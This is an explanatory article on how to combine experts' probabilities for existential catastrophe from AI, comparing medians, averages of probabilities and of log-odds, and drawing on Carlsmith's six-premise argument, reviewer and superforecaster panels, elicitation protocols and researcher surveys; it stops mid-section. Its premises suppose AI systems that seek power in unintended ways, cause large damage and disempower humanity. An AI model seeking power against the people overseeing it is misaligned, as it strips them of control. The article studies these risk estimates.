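# Combining expert probabilities on AI risk: medians, averages and whole distributions

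## The problem: many experts, no track record, one number wanted

Aggregation, or pooling, means turning several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability or one distribution. Statisticians and philosophers have compared pooling rules for decades, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) draws on work going back to 1961. The choice of rule matters a great deal when estimating how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nobody can measure this probability, so researchers ask experts, who disagree enormously. Twelve reviewers who had all read the same report on the subject gave answers between one in five million and more than three in four.

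Funders and governments still want one figure, because a 10% risk over a few decades would make the problem a top priority and a one-in-a-million risk probably would not. The figure they get depends on both the experts' answers and the method used to combine them.

### Probabilities for something that happens at most once

A subjective probability expresses how strongly one person expects an event, and comparing bets can give it a definite meaning. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation that recruited the twelve reviewers, explained this in a footnote to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form that Aschenbrenner (2021) and the others filled in. Suppose you can choose between winning $10,000 if a certain person becomes the next president and winning $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1. If you prefer the die, you think the person's chance is below 10%.

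A single probability combines uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance, so two experts who both answer 5% may know very different amounts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference.

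In many fields, we could judge experts by their track records. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, and anyone can check this after enough forecasts. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, and they also lack a base rate, meaning a frequency in similar past cases to start from. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reference classes that people have proposed for AI. They argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

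Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several candidate reference classes to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain control over the resources that humans now hold. They gave starting probabilities between 5% and 60%. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and takes it as a reason for concern that does not rest on speculation. That seems fair, but the range is twelvefold, so the estimate depends mostly on which class is chosen, and that choice is itself a judgement.

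The forecasts also can't be scored soon, because the questions typically run to 2070 or 2100. If the outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to score them. Survival would only slightly favour an expert who gave extinction a 1% chance over one who gave it 10%, because the first expected survival with 99% probability and the second with 90%.

### An argument in six premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, has drawn an unusually detailed set of published expert answers. It divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and puts a probability on each. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of all the reviewers, still calls the argument "a leading formulation" in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

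Each figure below is a premise probability, which is the probability that a step is true given that all earlier steps are true. The short labels come from the reviewers' questionnaire.

1. **Timelines, 65%.** By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve.
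2. **Incentives, 80%.** People have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems. Carlsmith's doubt is that collections of narrower, specialised systems might do the same work.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
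5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith stresses the size of this step: a trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, still a long way from the end of human control.
6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Because each probability already assumes the steps before it, one can multiply them:

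0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In a May 2022 note, he put his overall estimate above 10%.

He attached little weight to the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. So one careful person's central estimate, based on an argument he had built himself, varied by a factor of ten. He published numbers anyway because he thought they were a better way to communicate and disagree than phrases like "significant risk". Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts as an academic activity but object to their use in public policy.

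### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people, including several philosophers and AI researchers, to review a draft of the report and state their own probabilities. Twelve let Carlsmith publish their reviews, two of them anonymously (a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist). An economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published in that form. In 2023 a group of 21 superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding record on questions that have resolved, answered almost the same questionnaire.

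The table lists the twelve in order of their overall reviewer estimate, the probability each gave for the whole conclusion after assessing the argument. These views date from 2021 to 2023, and any of the twelve may think differently now. Aschenbrenner dated his to about July 2021, while Lifland's review was added to the set in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
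|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
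| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

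The last column is not always the product of the others. Kokotajlo's six premise probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall answer was 65%. Garfinkel's 0.4% is the product of his premise probabilities, but it surprised him. He wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, which is about five times as high.

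The reviewers may also have had different outcomes in mind. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel said he found it hard to put a probability on the central claim because he was unsure which futures count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

### Three rules that give one number

Two of the three common rules need only the probabilities themselves. The other needs odds. The odds of an event with probability p are

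odds = p / (1 − p)

so 20% is odds of 0.25 (one to four) and 80% is odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 for a probability of 50%, negative for smaller probabilities and positive for larger ones. They are symmetric around 50%, so a probability of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and 80% has log-odds of +1.39. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) converts log-odds L back to a probability.

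With answers p₁, p₂, …, pₙ from n experts, the rules are as follows.

- **Median.** Put the answers in order and take the middle one, or the mean of the two middle ones if n is even.
- **Average of probabilities (linear pool).** Take the ordinary mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. If some experts deserve more weight, multiply each answer by a weight and let the weights add up to 1.
- **Average of log-odds (logarithmic pool).** Convert each answer to log-odds, take the mean L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n, and convert back: 1 / (1 + e^(−L̄)). Multiplying the experts' odds together, taking the nth root and converting that to a probability gives the same result, hence the other name, the geometric mean of odds.

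*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of ways to combine forecasts from language models, treats the linear and logarithmic pools as one procedure: transform each forecast, average the transformed values, then reverse the transformation. The linear pool leaves the forecasts unchanged in the first step, while the logarithmic pool converts them to log-odds. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% and 100%, so one expert who answers 0% pulls the logarithmic pool down to 0%, however many others disagree. If another expert answers 100%, the formula is undefined, and the paper sets the result to 50% by convention.

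A panel of five made-up answers shows how far apart the rules can land.

| Answer | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 80% | 4 | +1.39 |

The median is 5%. The log-odds add up to −14.45, so their mean is −2.89, which converts back to a probability of 5.3%. The probabilities add up to 106.1%, so their average is 21.2%. The most worried expert's estimate accounts for 16 of those 21.2 percentage points.

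The median and the average of log-odds nearly agree for this panel by coincidence, as changing a single expert's answer shows. If the most worried expert moves from 80% to 95%, the median stays at 5%, but the average of log-odds rises to 7.1% and the average of probabilities to 24.2%. If instead the least worried expert moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the median stays at 5% and the average of probabilities at 21.2%, but the average of log-odds falls to 2.2%. It falls this far because a drop from 0.1% to 0.001%, though tiny in probability, is larger in log-odds than a drop from 80% to 20%.

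All of these results are below 50%, so every rule would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. *Every pooling rule has its world* makes the general point that counting how often pooled forecasts fall on the right side of 50% can fail to distinguish rules that give very different probabilities. Such a count would miss the difference between 5% and 21%, which is what matters for a catastrophe.

### Pooling the conclusions or pooling the premises

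When an argument has several steps, one also has to choose whether to pool the experts' overall answers or to pool their answers to each premise and multiply the pooled figures. The two methods can give different results, whichever pooling rule one uses.

Suppose two experts, Ann and Bob, each multiply their probabilities for two premises to get the probability of a conclusion. Ann gives the premises 90% and 10%, and Bob gives them 10% and 90%. Both arrive at 9%, so the average of their conclusions is 9%. Averaging by premise gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, a figure neither would accept. Averaging by premise can also give the lower figure. If Ann gives both premises 90% and Bob gives both 10%, their conclusions are 81% and 1%, with an average of 41%, while averaging by premise still gives 25%.

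The same thing happens with the real reviewers. Nine of the twelve gave a figure for all six premises, and the median of their overall answers is 3.5%. Their median premise probabilities, in order, are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, nearly three times as much. The results differ because the sceptics in the table doubt different premises. Garfinkel's lowest figure is 15% for alignment difficulty, Aschenbrenner's is 20% for disempowerment, and the first anonymous reviewer's is 10% for high-impact failures. Each of these low figures has little effect on the median for its premise, but it is enough to pull down that reviewer's overall answer.

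### Four positions

None of this arithmetic settles which rule is right. *Every pooling rule has its world* ties the choice to what the experts' numbers stand for. If the experts hold rival interpretations of which only one applies, a weighted average of probabilities is correct. If they started from the same prior and each saw separate evidence (conditionally independent evidence, in the technical phrase), their odds multiply. For AI risk, people defend four different answers:

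- Take the median, which stays where it is however extreme the outlying answers become.
- Average the probabilities, so that each expert's answer counts in proportion to its weight as a possible truth.
- Average the log-odds, so that differences between very small probabilities count as much as equal ratios of odds elsewhere on the scale.
- Keep the whole distribution of estimates, as *Dissolving AI Risk* does with a simulation from survey answers, and look at how much of it lies at low risk and how much at high.

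## How the probabilities are elicited

The four positions take the experts' numbers as given, but those numbers depend a good deal on how the question was asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the years. Their combined answer put the 50% point 17 years ahead. Others received the years and filled in the probabilities, and their combined answer put it 34 years ahead. Expert elicitation is the practice of designing questions so that the answers depend on what the experts know and as little as possible on the form of the question.

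### From a question to a pooled answer

A careful elicitation has six steps. The example here is Carlsmith's fourth premise, that power-seeking AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage.

1. Define the event. Somebody who could see the whole future should be able to say whether it happened. "Serious harm from AI" fails this test. A trillion dollars of damage by 2070 comes much closer, though the organisers would still have to settle which damage counts as caused by AI. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its researcher surveys explains, the project tries out its questions on people who talk aloud about what they think each one means.
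2. Train the experts. They practise on questions with known answers, which shows the overconfident ones that they are overconfident. For a conditional premise they also practise assuming the earlier steps, even steps they think unlikely.
3. Collect private answers, before anyone hears a colleague's number and drifts towards it.
4. Share the reasons. Everyone sees the answers, usually without names, and the experts explain what moved them.
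5. Collect revised answers, again in private.
6. Aggregate the revised answers.

Sharing reasons removes disagreement that comes from misread questions or from facts that only one person knew. Garfinkel's doubt about which futures count as permanent disempowerment would come up at this point, and the group could agree on a definition. The spread that remains after the second round is closer to real disagreement about the future. The large surveys of AI researchers aggregate private answers without this step, so their spread also includes disagreement from misread questions and unshared facts.

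### Formula or discussion

Three established methods follow roughly these steps and differ mainly in how they get from many answers to one.

| Method | How the experts exchange views | What each expert gives | How one result comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing and without names, through an organiser, over several rounds | Usually one number per question | By formula, often the median of the last round |
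| IDEA protocol | Open discussion between two private rounds | Lowest, highest and best estimate | By formula, usually an average of the revised best estimates |
| Sheffield framework | A meeting led by a facilitator, after private answers | A range, a median and quartiles | By discussion, until the group agrees on one distribution |

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s, partly to stop senior or talkative people from dominating a panel. Because the experts never talk to each other, they may go on misunderstanding each other. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk but doesn't ask them to agree, and the answers they give afterwards stay private. In the Sheffield framework, the group has to agree on the probability distribution a rational impartial observer would hold after listening to the whole discussion, but nobody has to adopt it as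 a personal view.

In a good discussion, experts can notice that three of them rely on the same piece of evidence and count it only once, which no formula can do. The organisers also don't have to choose between medians and averages, but only because the group makes that choice informally. It is hard to say what the impartial observer would believe after hearing a discussion between Thorstad and Soares, the least and the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers.

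*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With business as usual, the panel put 18 of them above 10%. Five, including AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10% even in a scenario with pragmatic safety measures.

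Those figures are for a much smaller event than the one in Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070, although they look far more alarming. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the loss threshold.

The panel judged each of these risks as a whole. A misuse risk model splits such a judgement into parameters that experts can estimate separately, such as how many groups attempt an attack each year, how often an attempt succeeds and how much damage a success does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 groups try each year, 1% succeed and a success costs $500 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI help raises the attempts to 30 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $450 million. A malware analyst may have good grounds for estimating the success rate but none for estimating the number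 of attackers, so a modeller can put each question to the people who know most about it. The model then multiplies the answers, so the result can again depend on whether the modeller pools the experts' estimates for each step or their conclusions.

### Ranges instead of points

An expert who answers 5% may be fairly settled on it or may be wavering between 0.1% and 40%. Asking for a range distinguishes these cases and makes people think of reasons for both a low and a high answer before they commit to one. For a one-off event, the range describes where the expert's probability might end up after more thought or evidence. Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises gave roughly this kind of range, from about 0.1% to about 40%.

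Asking experts only for their best guesses leaves out how uncertain each expert is. Across many forecasting questions about AI, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to this uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts.

For the date of an event, three points are enough to sketch a whole distribution. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability. The curve, a cumulative gamma distribution with one parameter for shape and one for scale, gives the probability that the event will have happened by any given year. This makes scoring depend less on a single date. If an expert gives an event a high probability by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the forecast scores badly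 for that one date, although it was nearly right. Three points also reveal impossible answers, and Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 responses in which the probabilities failed to rise with time.

They then pooled the curves in two ways. Taking the median of each parameter gave a steeper curve than averaging the probabilities year by year, but both curves reached 50% in almost the same year. The choice of method therefore mattered most at the ends of the curve, which is a problem for anyone worried about an early arrival. A gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, even if the expert thinks human-level machines may never arrive. In an earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents could tick a box marked "never", and 16.5% did so when asked for the year by which they would be 90% sure of human-level machines.

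AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on the distribution when a summary has to be short. Its example is that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103.

### Answers of 0%, 100% and 50%

Taken literally, an answer of 0% or 100% means that no evidence could change the expert's mind. Odds of zero, for example, stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Few people mean this. Some are rounding, and some have no better option on the form. Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose probabilities in steps of 1%, so anyone who put a risk at one in a thousand had to enter 0% or 1%. Others may have misread the question. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding or half the computing gains, they received many more answers of 0%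 and 100% than they expected, and suspected a misunderstanding.

When an expert answers zero, it is best to ask again, perhaps in the form "one in how many?". An analyst who has only the finished data must drop the zero, keep it, or replace it with some small number. The choice of number greatly affects the average of log-odds. In a panel of five, replacing one expert's zero with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% makes the pooled odds four times as high.

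A respondent who answers 50% may have judged the event as likely as not, or may simply not know. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people often write 50% to mean "fifty-fifty, who knows". Suppose 90 respondents average 5% and another ten write 50% because they have no idea. The average of all hundred is 9.5%, nearly double, though the ten have contributed no information. Asking for a range would usually identify these respondents, because theirs would run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

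### Rewards for questions that nobody can score

Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy on an ordinary question once the answer is known, but nobody can collect such a payment on a question about extinction by 2100. AI Impacts has experimented with how much to pay its respondents to raise the response rate. These payments reward people for taking part, so how much effort they put into each answer is up to them.

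Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, scores forecasters against the answer of another skilled group instead of the unknown outcome. Two groups work on the same question separately, and each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other group's median. Suppose the bonus is $100 minus $1,000 times the squared difference, with probabilities written as decimals. If the other group's median is 4%, a forecaster who works hard and arrives at 5% loses ten cents, while one who guesses 20% without much thought loses $25.60. If a forecaster believes that the other group is competent and looks at the same evidence, her best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at their answer.

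But suppose her own estimate is 30% and she expects the others to say 3%. If she is right about them, an honest answer costs her $72.90, while answering 3% costs her nothing. The scheme therefore rewards forecasters for hiding their disagreement, which seems a serious drawback for AI risk, where the disagreement is most of what there is to learn. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for both the forecaster's own estimate and her prediction of the other group's, and paying only for the prediction, but then the estimate they care about is unpaid again.

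The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is meant to reward honest answers even from people who think they are in a minority. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts how many others will pick it. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate term rewards accurate predictions.

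Suppose 100 experts are asked whether the risk of AI catastrophe is above 10%. They all predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. Each "yes" earns a score of ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. "Yes" scores higher, even though it is the minority answer, because it was more common than the experts predicted.

Honest answers score well under Bayesian truth serum because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who thinks the risk is high suspects that others who saw similar evidence do too, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the panel predicts on average. The proof assumes a large panel whose members started from the same prior, and people who disagree about AI risk by a factor of a million probably didn't. They may also misjudge what their colleagues think. Only 10% of the 671 researchers Grace and colleagues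 asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, although the forecasts ranged very widely. The serum also rewards only sincerity, so a sincere panel can still be wrong.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. The surveys drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026.

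For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in any of six leading venues the year before, and 15% took part. Respondents who got an extinction question saw one of three wordings, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | 2022: number, mean, median | 2023: number, mean, median |
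|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149, 15.7%, 5% | 1,321, 16.2%, 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162, 20.5%, 10% | 661, 19.4%, 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 655, 14.4%, 5% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot exceed the probability of extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher answers, with twice the median. The gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine.

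The answer format also affected the estimates. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, in line with the direct questions, but the mean was only 9%. Very high answers were evidently rarer when raising one percentage meant lowering another. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Those who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues doubt that their own respondents' estimates would drop as much, since those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

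Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. The evidence on wording supports a milder version of this complaint, that a different question could well have produced lower numbers. Nobody has shown which wording produces the most accurate estimates.

Who is asked can affect the result as much as how the question is worded. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people answered. Their mean probability of an existential catastrophe, given human-level machines, was 18%. The mean was 24% among the 72 respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among the 29 most-cited AI authors who answered. Weighting the four groups equally would have lowered the overall mean to 14%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from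 the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk, who answered a version of the AI Impacts question. These people had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number.

AI Impacts surveys a much broader population. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Korzekwa and his co-authors found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits they could check, but researchers worried about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

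Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives 19,874 invitations, 2,052 responses (10%) and 1,580 people in the final analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

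In the new survey, the general wording gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. All three wordings together gave a mean of 18.2% from 1,489 answers, compared with about 16.6% for the 2023 answers pooled the same way. The median for the general wording doubled in a year, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. This is probably because people answer in round numbers. When the share of respondents giving at least 10% passes one half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even if only a few people have changed their minds. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in the new survey. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of the new answers runs from 1% to 25%.

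## The case for the median

In the AI Impacts surveys, a minority of researchers with very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. People who prefer the median think a minority shouldn't have that much influence. A very high answer may come from someone with a rare insight, but it may also come from someone who misread the question or typed 90 instead of 9, and the organisers usually can't tell which.

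### What one answer can do

An extreme answer can become more extreme without changing the median, as in the made-up panel of five. If one expert's answer moves from one side of the median to the other, the median of an odd-numbered panel moves no further than the next answer in order. Someone would need to control about half the panel to move the median wherever they wanted.

The other rules give less protection against one extreme answer. With n experts, one person can move the average of probabilities by up to 100/n percentage points. For a panel of 21 that is almost five points, which is a lot if most of the panel is below 1%. One person can move the average of log-odds by any amount.

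The median also gives experts little reason to exaggerate. Suppose five experts believe 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 30%, and the one at 20% wants funders to take the problem more seriously. If the organisers average the probabilities, she can raise the result from 11.6% to 27.4% by claiming 99%. If they take the median, the result is 5% whether she says 20% or 99%. She could change it only by answering below 5%, which would lower it.

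Wargame referees, who judge whether a player's move would have succeeded, reached the same rule through practice. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites a practitioner's guide that recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, to limit the effect of outliers. The preprint itself uses a panel of four AI judges. Leaving out one judge and taking the median of the other three changed the pass-or-fail outcome in 3.8% of cases. This figure measures only stability, since nobody knows which rulings were correct.

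### Zeros, vague answers and scales

The median depends on the exact values of only the one or two middle answers. For the rest, only their order matters, so an answer of 0% needs no special treatment, and neither does an answer given as a bound. Two of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave their overall estimates as "<0.001%" and ">77%". Anyone who averages the twelve has to choose a number for each of these, but the median is 2.75% regardless.

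Three of the 21 superforecasters who later reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave even vaguer overall answers: "less than 1%", "well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". Whatever exact numbers these three meant, the median of the 21 lies between 0.2% and 0.4%. Another forecaster's answer appears as 0.0%, which, if taken literally, would make the combined probability zero when averaging log-odds.

For an odd number of answers, the median is also the same on every scale, because converting probabilities to odds or log-odds doesn't change their order. For an even number, the median can depend on the scale used to find the midpoint of the two middle answers. Among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, these are 2% and 3.5%, and their midpoint is 2.75% in probabilities and 2.65% in log-odds, a negligible difference.

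A median is also easier to explain to a minister or a journalist than an average of log-odds, because it means that half the panel gave a higher probability and half gave a lower one.

Medians can also combine whole probability curves. Suppose three experts give a milestone a 10%, 30% and 60% chance by 2040, and a 20%, 70% and 80% chance by 2060. The median curve passes through 30% in 2040 and 70% in 2060. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) shows that such curves are better calibrated than averaged ones if the experts are independent and each is well calibrated. Averaging tends to make the combined curve too flat, because it adds the differences between the experts to the uncertainty each expressed.

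Those conditions are hard to meet for AI risk. Nobody can check the experts' calibration on catastrophes, and reviewers who have all read the same report are hardly independent. Medians have also tended to be more accurate than averages of probabilities on resolved yes-or-no questions, but most of those questions had much shorter time horizons.

### A panel with two camps

The median does not depend on how far away the other answers are, which is a weakness when that distance matters. Suppose six of eleven experts say 1% and five say 90%. The median is 1%. If one of the six changes her answer to 90%, the median becomes 90%, although the other ten experts have not changed theirs. The average of the probabilities rises from 41% to just under 50%.

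The median would still have been 1% if the five had said 2% instead of 90%. A government deciding how much to spend on safety would surely want to know whether the panel agrees that the risk is small or nearly half its members expect a disaster.

If the camps are the same size, the median is the midpoint between them, here 45.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. The median also depends on the scale in this case, since taking the midpoint in log-odds gives 23%.

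Real panels can be split this way, sometimes by design. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project run in April and May 2023, whose organisers recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. Equal numbers make sense for finding out why the camps disagree, but adding one person to either side would move the median of the whole group into that camp. The median would therefore mostly reflect whom the organisers had invited.

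The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers are more evenly spread, so their median is less sensitive to a change in one answer. It would still have risen from 2.75% to 6.25% if the anonymous reviewer who said 2% had said 90%.

The median also loses information when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three experts all start at 1%, and each then learns something independent that alone would justify 5%. Together, the three pieces of evidence justify about 59%, but the median is still 5%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* applies this kind of criticism to every rule whose result stays between the lowest and highest answers, which includes averages.

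### The Good Judgment exercise

The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's argument is the most detailed use of medians for AI risk. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022. After the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over and paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for the work.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters worked through the premises on their own. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge each other's views. Other superforecasters added judgements there too. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for final updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

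| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone, September 2022 | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| *Six premises multiplied* | *5%* | *0.9%* | *0.2%* |

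The superforecasters ended up with higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. Multiplying their first four medians gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave that a 40% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 5%.

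The overall median of 0.3% describes most of the estimates well but doesn't reflect a sizeable minority. Eighteen of the 21 gave a single number for the overall probability in September 2022. Thirteen of those were at or below 0.8%, and the other five were between 5% and 15%. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the low median, since it was about 0.15% for the AI experts and 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave one number.

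Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters some broader questions. Their final medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI did exist by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. The 40% is hard to reconcile with the 80% the same group gave to Carlsmith's first premise, which is also about very capable AI by 2070. The definitions differ, so both figures can be right, but Carlsmith left open whether the differences justify so large a gap.

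### Why Carlsmith moved only somewhat

Carlsmith lowered his confidence a little after seeing the superforecasters' results. He reasoned that higher numbers would have made him more confident in his view, so lower numbers had to make him less confident. The size of the change depended on how much the results surprised him, and he thought he would have guessed beforehand that their numbers would be lower.

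He gave three reasons for not moving his estimate further. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' bare numbers, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And his original estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

His first reason is weaker than it looks, and he nearly said so. Much of a forecaster's skill may lie in judging how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to put into a written argument. A panel could therefore be right even if its members explain their reasoning badly.

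He was also reluctant to defer on the last premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because he saw it as largely a question of ethics. That seems right, since a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little help in deciding what a good future would be. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% only raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap between 0.2% and his 5% comes from the disempowerment premise, which is a forecast rather than an ethical judgment.

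### Why the medians don't multiply

The superforecasters' final medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

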